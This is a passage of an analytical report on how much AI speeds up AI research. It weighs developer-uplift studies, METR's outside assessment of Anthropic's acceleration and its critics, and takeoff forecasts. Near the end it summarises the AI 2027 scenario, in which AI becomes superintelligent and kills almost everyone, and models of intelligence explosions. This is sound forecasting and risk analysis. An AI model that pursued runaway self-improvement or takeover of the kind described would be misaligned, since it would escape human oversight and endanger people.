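| Time needed for the new workload, without and with AI | 3 times |

The value figure assumes that documents and code are both necessary, so more code is worth less if the documents don't keep up. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives the same ordering for a general model. This ordering holds if people divide their time sensibly and know where AI helps them, but the 2025 trial gives some reason to doubt that they do.

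The gap between value and speed widens when people do things only because AI has made them easy. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) gives examples from his workplace, including completely reworking a project's statistics for a single check and building a tool to visualise the dependencies between a project's tasks.

METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff actually spent. For one person, about 47% of the estimated time was for work they would not have done without AI. METR therefore treats the ratios as a soft upper bound on how much AI raised each person's productivity.

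Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, they completed work that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours unaided, up from 2% a year earlier. This is good evidence that the way these engineers work has changed, but Epoch AI regards the time estimates as an upper bound.

Survey respondents also report larger gains in speed than in value. In METR (2026), 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of the value of their work with AI were only 1.4 to 2 times the value without it. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both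 had overstated the gain.

### From individuals to a company

A company gains less than its programmers do if their extra code has to wait for someone to review it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal for each engineer to be merging twice as many pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) within a year.

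The company nearly reached the goal in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they gained experience. The researchers compared each developer's output with their earlier output and, to account for the general trend, with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed. With strict controls for the calendar month, they estimate a gain of about 1.5 times at the observed level of use.

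The added pull requests were larger, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company later reversed changes at about the same rate as before, so quality did not obviously fall. There was almost no gain in the oldest code, which fits the METR trial's poor results on mature projects. The researchers could not randomize who used AI, and they consider the company an unusually favourable case.

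*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Final products increased less, as the table shows.

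| Output | With all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work at the next. If these two inputs mattered equally at the start, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26% without more human work. The observed gains are larger partly because agents now also help with later stages. In four app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, although developers released more of them in most of the marketplaces.

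AI companies may turn more of their coding gains into results, because they can use experimental code without releasing it. The study does not cover internal software, so it doesn't show whether they do. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has also found that code review now holds back its work.

Kwa estimates personal uplift at Anthropic from the amount of code its contributors merge. They merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives a personal uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8 times.

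The uplift is close to three whether code can replace other work easily or not. If replacement is hard, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers must have become 23 times as fast at coding but now spend only 17% of their time on it. If it is easy, with an elasticity of 3, they are only about four times as fast but spend 95% of their time coding. The assumption that coding took half of researchers' time matters much more, since the first calculation would give an uplift of 1.9 if the share were 30%.

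AI may also write longer code than people do for the same purpose. By a rough estimate, developers in METR's first trial wrote 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for that would reduce Kwa's estimate from 2.8 to about 2.1. He settles on about 2.5, though some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Research also needs chips, and AI assistance does not increase their number. Kwa uses a formula suggested by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to personal uplift raised to the power of 0.55 if compute stays the same. By this formula, a personal uplift of 2.5 makes the company's research only about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take a personal uplift of 3.5.

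### From a company's research to AI progress

Faster research speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because models also improve through larger training runs. Suppose larger runs account for half of a company's yearly gains and better algorithms for the rest. If AI makes algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast and training runs grow at the same rate as before, models improve 1.35 times as fast.

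It is also hard to infer AI's contribution from faster progress. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, but the cause appears to be reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. People could have developed that method without help from AI. Progress may also speed up because a company hired more researchers or bought more chips for experiments.

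The speedup people report in their own work can be much larger than the speedup in AI progress. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR's autumn 2026 study found Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, while staff in informal polls put their own speedup at around 12 times.

### The companies' own figures

The 80% mentioned earlier is Anthropic's own figure for the share of its merged code that Claude writes, but The Decoder put the share above 90%, so it matters which code is counted. An 80% share could mean that the company produces five times as much code as before, if people still write as much as they did, or no more than before, if Claude has only replaced their typing.

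Other data also show that the share of AI-written code is a poor guide to speed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end, but output had only doubled. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this raised code output by 3.6%.

Anthropic has also relied on staff surveys, some with fewer than 20 people. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that one such survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small size and the framing of its questions.

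The 26% given earlier for August comes from an index Anthropic published in September 2026, which tracks the research and development that Claude leads with at most high-level supervision. The index was under 1% in February. It is more useful than the share of code because it also covers other research work, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Outside reviewers would need to rate a sample to check the result.

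Even if the ratings are right, the index does not measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the time-share calculation would give a speed-up of at most 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also assists with work that people lead. The index counts a task only when Claude needs little enough supervision on it, so a modest improvement could add many tasks at once, and the sharp rise may exaggerate how much Claude improved.

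OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. The company both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The help could range from one short correction to hours of work, so this share alone doesn't show how much time the agents saved. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, which fits their poor research judgement in the shadow evaluations.

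By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of their own. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this does not show how many researchers the agents could replace. A day an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as a day in which it makes a discovery.

OpenAI reports that researchers now ask for less help in one of its main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. This is better evidence of a real benefit because it suggests that agents are solving problems that used to take up other people's time, though only in troubleshooting. OpenAI expects overall progress to increase less than its measures of agent activity.

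Google's evidence is narrower. The 2024 trial measured a single task with tools that are now old. AlphaEvolve cut training time by only 1%, but that is a direct saving in producing a model. The Indian Express reports that in autumn 2026 Google DeepMind supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown. This indicates something about how Google DeepMind views the risks, but it doesn't measure how much AI has sped up its research.

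### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence would measure AI progress itself and show that AI caused it to speed up. No single method does both well. The table lists the evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it measures | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code and the share AI writes | Volume of code | More code need not mean more research, and AI may write longer code for the same purpose. |
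| Self-reported speed-ups | Perceived task or personal uplift | Developers misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points in the 2025 trial. Questions about value are better than questions about speed. |
| Benchmarks and time horizons | What AI can do in tests | The tests are repeatable, but they leave out the time people spend instructing and checking AI. |
| Work logs and automation indices | Task uplift, or the share of work AI does | They cover real work, but often depend on an AI judge and include tasks chosen because AI does them well. |
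| Field studies | Personal and company output | They follow real output for months or years, but people choose when and how much to use AI. |
| Controlled trials | Usually task uplift | Chance decides who uses AI, so the cause is clear unless people withhold tasks or drop out. |
| Progress per unit of compute | AI progress | It measures the result that matters and excludes gains from larger training runs, but not other causes such as extra staff. |

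Time horizons rank low because they leave out most of what determines uplift. METR (2026) explains that converting them into research speed would require data on how long people spend prompting an agent, waiting for it, checking its work and writing code themselves. Some tasks are worth delegating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a horizon measured at 50% success is little help for those tasks.

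A company would track its algorithmic efficiency to measure progress per unit of compute. If efficiency used to triple each year and now rises fivefold, it is improving about 1.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. The company would then have to work out how much of the change came from more researchers and more chips for experiments. An outsider would need access to the company's internal records to do this.

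## An outside assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

METR had access to Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. On 5 November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the fullest outside measurement so far of how much AI speeds up an AI company. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that the company's use of AI probably caused most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can check the size of the acceleration better than its cause.

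### Access and independence

According to METR's list, reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the information it could use included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and the history of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning. METR could therefore look up training compute figures that outsiders have had to guess since 2024. It also interviewed about 15 key staff and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. The interviews left out the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few items altogether.

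METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. In a May review, it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that the report did not account for the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

### Measuring the acceleration

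Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Both versions use item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal scores to the public ones, so the two indices are not directly comparable.

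To detect acceleration, an analyst plots the scores against time, fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, and divides the second slope by the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year before the date and 19 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9.

Using October 2025 as the dividing date, METR estimates that Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast afterward as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

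METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the redacted evidence, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR. The team disagreed, but most of those who worked on the project accept the estimate, even though METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute.

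### Attributing it to AI

Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but steady growth had already contributed to the earlier slope, so compute could explain the steeper line only if it had started growing faster. On Epoch AI's index, tripling training compute adds about 7 points. If Anthropic's index worked the same way and its compute had been tripling every year, compute would have had to grow about twelvefold a year to add the 9 extra points in the example above. METR saw the real figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

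Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have sped Anthropic up. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

The public evidence that AI became the main cause is mostly timing and personal accounts. The line steepens at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions had been discovered "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

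METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon. People still lead the work, so the acceleration comes mainly from AI assistance rather than full automation.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks this share has grown over time and that other causes played a large role in late 2025. If the causes simply add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 figure. Anthropic's rate of progress would then be about 1.7 times the old rate with AI alone, and about 1.2 times with only the other causes.

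A speedup of 1.7 is more than the estimates in the previous section suggest. There, Kwa's figure of 2.5 for personal uplift implied that models would improve only 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, a speedup of 1.7 would require a personal uplift of about five.

Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported a much larger speed-up, 12-fold, in Slack polls. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had claimed a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had raised similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, including what exactly the question was and how long people had spent answering it. A fivefold uplift is between Kwa's estimate and the staff's, and Kwa's data end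 in June, before Anthropic had finished training its newest models. METR's attribution is therefore plausible, but it requires a larger benefit from AI than the better individual studies have found.

### How unreleased models raised the estimate

Anthropic had been publishing estimates of its own acceleration in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. These estimates were lower than METR's.

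| Source | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | less than 2 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | at least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 times |
| METR, November 2026 | 1.9 times |

The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training these models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. The rising estimates are weak evidence that Anthropic sped up further during the autumn, because they also reflect what each document counted.

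The August report gave the figure as "less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it used Anthropic's private numbers, so the wording was accurate but didn't show readers how close the figure was to 2. According to KSL, METR compared the public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

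### Weak points in the measurement

METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, different sets of benchmarks, and without certain models. Almost every version gave a ratio of about 2, so the result does not depend on one odd score. But these checks can't correct a problem that affects the whole index or comparison.

One such problem, which METR acknowledges, is that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly during the base period, 2023 to 2025. If its normal rate was 12 points a year instead of the 10 in the example, a rise to 19 would be a 1.6-fold acceleration, not 1.9-fold.

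The dividing date matters for a similar reason. Scores never lie exactly on a line, so anyone who searches a long series for its sharpest bend will find one even if the underlying growth was steady. There is some independent reason to choose October 2025, because Claude became much better at long coding tasks around then. A stronger test would fix the date in advance, or judge the bent line by how well it predicts later scores. Epoch AI used the second approach in its study of acceleration, fitting several curves and comparing how well they predicted data not used to fit them.

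The philosopher Toby Ord has offered the most specific objection. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he finds that progress sped up by a factor of only about 1.4. In the example, a company would gain the same 19 points in a year if it sped up from 10 to 14 points a year and also made a single 5-point jump.

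The jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was certainly large. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from its estimate of that improvement. If later models had returned to the old trend, their scores should have lowered the fitted slope. Instead, the estimate rose when METR added three of them. This is evidence against a pure one-off jump, but it doesn't rule out 1.4, because the later models may also have benefited from unusually large runs.

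Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were only the unredacted part of METR's evidence and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the evidence Anthropic redacted made it take the doubling more seriously. But readers can't see that evidence and would have to take it on trust, so Ord's objection remains the best available correction to the public figure.

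Most tasks in the index also have answers that a computer can check, and agents do much better on these than on open-ended questions. A doubling on the index could therefore accompany a smaller improvement in research judgement, and METR says it is unsure how far the acceleration extends to less well-defined work.

METR also explains why the index might understate progress. Mathematics scores have not accelerated much, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades. A benchmark of questions with known answers can't measure that kind of advance.

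Even the meaning of "twice as fast" depends on the scale. The forum post *General capability* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase as going from 115 to 130. Modelling assumptions determine the size of a point. But each threefold increase in training compute adds roughly the same number of points, so the slope can be read as the rate at which models gain the equivalent of extra compute. A slope twice as steep does not necessarily mean that the models became useful, or dangerous, twice as fast.

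### Why Epoch AI's public index looks different

Epoch AI's index tracks the best score of any company. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared, and estimated the new rate at about 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, it estimated a rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. These figures show one acceleration at the public frontier, in 2024, and no second one in 2026.

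METR's result could still be right, because a company can accelerate without speeding up the frontier. Suppose the best public model gains 15 points a year, and a company that is 10 points behind goes from gaining 10 points a year to gaining 19. Its progress is now 1.9 times as fast, but after a year it is still 6 points behind, and the public trend has not changed. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with rivals' models than with its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

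Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025 would also be weaker evidence of AI-driven research if the company was catching up with its competitors. It may have benefited from reasoning models later than they did, in which case part of the speed-up would be a delayed version of the acceleration Epoch AI found in 2024. This is consistent with METR's estimate that other causes mattered a good deal in late 2025.

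The two indices also include different models. thezvi notes that, with only released models, one can argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. The models that undermine this reading were still internal to Anthropic when METR did its analysis. Differences between the benchmarks could also matter. Mathematics scores have not accelerated much, so an index that gives them more weight will show less acceleration than one dominated by coding.

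The economist Karthik Tadepalli, whose two-part model of capability and efficiency appeared earlier, checked METR's result against public data. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced. More data should help distinguish between the explanations. If Anthropic was only catching up, its progress should slow towards the industry's usual rate as it reaches the front. If AI-assisted research is the cause, Epoch AI's index should rise faster once companies release models like the ones METR saw.

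### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the report's findings depended on the redacted material. The redactions covered most of the reasoning behind the 80% attribution and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

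For example, METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic improvements would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its final view. Without the evidence, nobody else can tell whether METR is uncertain because the data is poor or because researchers interpret good data differently. The finding is a reason to doubt that a bottleneck is already slowing Anthropic, but it is weak evidence about what the elasticity between researchers and compute would be under full automation.

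Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, making the risks worse. That is a reasonable argument against publishing technical methods. It is a weaker argument against publishing totals, such as the share of research spending that goes to running AI, because competitors could not learn from them how to improve a model.

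Anthropic also had a financial interest in the findings. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq two weeks after METR's report, and investors may like evidence of rapid progress. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* compares the company's warnings about its own technology to a song its author has heard since 2019. McCandlish says the work with METR began earlier in the year, in anticipation of faster progress. The error in the public August report also made Anthropic look slower, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to exaggerate. The share sale gives more reason to have the redacted evidence checked than to assume the estimate is too high.

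### How researchers and Anthropic responded

McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and the models it expects to build.

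The report most affected the views of people who had expected less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa uses, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong, and he now expects superintelligence sooner. His change of mind carries some weight because he had based his earlier estimate on a worked-out model of how individual gains turn into company-wide progress. But like other readers of the public report, he could not see the redacted evidence, so his agreement does not independently confirm the report.

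McCandlish also promised that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace. The most useful addition would be the evidence behind the 80%, since that figure distinguishes a feedback loop from a company that had a good year. METR assessed only Anthropic. A similar study of OpenAI could test whether catching up explains Anthropic's acceleration, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he supports independent evaluators with employee-like access.

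## Forecasting how fast a takeoff would be

Within a week of METR's report on Anthropic, several forecasters had brought forward their dates for very powerful AI. As thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, points out, people who compare such dates are often talking about different events. Three forecasts need to stay separate:

- when AI will be able to do AI research without people;
- how much faster AI progress will then become;
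- how soon the rest of the world will feel the effects.

An early date for one milestone does not imply an early date for the others. Someone could expect automated research in 2027 and a tenfold speed-up after it, and still expect most hospitals and factories to work in 2030 much as they do today.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours. He argued partly from evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have a similar design, but humans can do far more.

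Hanson replied that innovations come from many people and firms, who trade with and copy each other, so no single project could outgrow the rest of the world. But he also suggested, extrapolating from the earlier shifts to farming and to industry, that the world economy might one day double in a week to a month. He and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether the gains would be concentrated in one place.

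In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is excellent at it, and people would already be using the mediocre version.

So far, Hanson has been closer to right on concentration. Several companies have models of similar ability, and building them took vast numbers of chips rather than one team's insight. But Yudkowsky expected the jump to come after AI could improve itself, so this evidence doesn't refute him yet. Hanson also expected specialised tools to matter more than general systems, and general models have done better than he predicted. Christiano's definition remains untested because world output grows about 3% a year, which doubles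 it in 23 years, while doubling it in four years would require 19% a year.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did disagree about one prediction, whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In forecasts that Christiano published in 2022, he gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so it is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano says that underestimating the speed of progress is the most obvious way he has been wrong.

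Christiano, now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He bases this partly on progress in mathematics, where he thinks AI produced more advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he asks what would happen if the same happened in machine learning, though he accepts that it is messier and more limited by compute. By his 2018 definition, superintelligence in 2027 could still be part of a slow takeoff if the economy took many years to put it to use.

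### The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of a fast takeoff, is a story that follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025. In early 2026, AI helps the company make software progress 1.5 times as fast as people could alone. AI takes over all coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later, and from 2028 robots build more robots. The story has two endings, and in the one its authors thought more likely, the company keeps racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

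The AI 2027 team chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, although their median dates were later. Co-author Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggests reading the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped estimate when AI would automate coding, says in its own *AI 2027* page that it put less probability on an early date than the main team did.

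To estimate how long the takeoff would last, the team asked how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided by the speed-up that AI would provide. Suppose people would need four years to get from automated coding to a fully automated researcher, and AI makes the work five times as fast. That step would then take just under ten months. If the next step would take people 20 years, but AI now makes the work 25 times as fast, it would also take just under ten months.

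The scenario's dates did not come from this calculation. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that the team finished the takeoff forecast late, when changing the scenario's dates would have been a lot of work. The forecast mainly set out the reasoning behind the scenario, so the match between them does not independently support either.

The team, the AI Futures Project, has revised its views several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed its forecast for the automation of coding back by three to five years, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In February 2026, the team compared the scenario with events and found that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the team then expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) between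 2029 and 2032.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again because coding agents had improved and spread faster than expected. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The grading gives a similar date of early 2028, because at 65% of the scenario's pace, the 23 months from its publication to automated coding become 35.

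The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means an AI so capable that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

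On one reading, METR's estimates mean that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put the company five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's figure of 1.5 for early 2026 covers only software progress, while the 1.7 covers all progress, including gains from larger training runs. If larger runs normally account for half of all progress, software must be improving about 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI. If METR is right, the December 2025 revision predicted too little speed-up before full automation.

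Lifland and colleagues use several methods to get from the 1.7 to a date:

| Method | Median or projected arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each capability-index point to software research | July or December 2027 |
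| Extend Anthropic's figures for the automation of its research | late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. The February date has a further weakness, because even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance, so at most 40 runs in a thousand would pass the filter. When something that unlikely under a model happens, the model itself may be wrong, and the runs that pass are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues look for the fault but reach no firm conclusion.

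The revision also depends on METR's measurement. If Ord's correction is right and Anthropic sped up by a factor of 1.4 rather than 1.9, AI's 80% share of that speedup is a factor of only about 1.3. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a later OpenAI study contained richer data than METR's public report and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar metric. This is the strongest evidence against treating Anthropic's acceleration as typical, though OpenAI was measuring its own progress.

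thezvi puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which seems more reasonable than calling it likely. Small errors in an estimate of acceleration become large errors in a date. Even the straight-line extrapolation with a median of July 2027 leaves a 35% chance of a later year, according to therandomarchivist, in *2027*.

### How large and how quick the speed-up would be

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought ask what would happen after automation, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start when AI can replace human AI researchers completely, and their model has three uncertain inputs:

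- the initial speed-up in software progress, from 2 to 32 times;
- the returns to research effort, r, from 0.4 to 3.6;
- the room left for software to improve, from 6 to 16 factors of ten.

They draw values from these ranges many times and simulate each case. In about 60% of cases, more than three years of AI progress fit into less than one year. In about 20%, more than ten years do. They stress that these numbers depend heavily on guesswork.

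A "year of progress" here means the usual yearly gain from software and compute together, but the explosion has to produce that gain from software alone. If software efficiency and compute have each been tripling every year, three years of progress are a 729-fold gain. Software alone would normally take six years to provide that, so it would have to improve at six times its usual pace to do it in one year. Ten years of progress require a gain of about 3.5-billion-fold, or nine and a half factors of ten. About a third of the range that Davidson and Houlden consider for how much software can still improve is below that. If only six factors of ten were left, the explosion would end after a little over six years' worth of progress, however high r was.

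Their probabilities don't account for when automated research will arrive, so someone who gives it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 should give only about a 30% chance that it arrives by then and compresses three years of progress into one. The result also depends heavily on r, and calculations by Naam and by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in mid-2026.

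### Extrapolating time horizons

A simpler approach is to extend the trend in METR's time horizons. In the 13 months to March 2026, the horizon doubled about four times, to at least 16 hours. A three-month project takes a person about 500 working hours, which is five more doublings. At the same pace, models would be able to complete projects of that length in July 2027. With the doubling time of about seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025, they would be able to do so in early 2029. Forecasts that models will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028 fall between these dates and correspond to a doubling every five to six months.

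METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, had estimated much more loosely that agents might match human researchers on such projects in under a decade if trends held. The newer forecasts give earlier dates mainly because the trend got steeper.

This method assumes the least about the feedback loop, but it forecasts only a test score. A 500-hour horizon would be good evidence that AI can carry out long projects, but weaker evidence that it can choose them, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly.

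### What researchers and forecasters expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of compute.

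Most of those at leading companies saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People inside the companies had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong, and some academics said that raising the subject could harm their careers. The companies also attract people who already believe in the technology, and they need to impress investors. Either group could be biased, so the split is weak evidence about who is right.

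The sample can't show what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They looked for people who had published on the subject and found others through professional contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before nearly all the evidence from 2026 appeared.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", who have done well in forecasting tournaments. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median forecast for its arrival was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

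Those dates are about 20 years later than the AI Futures Project's, partly because the milestones differ.

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median in April 2026) |
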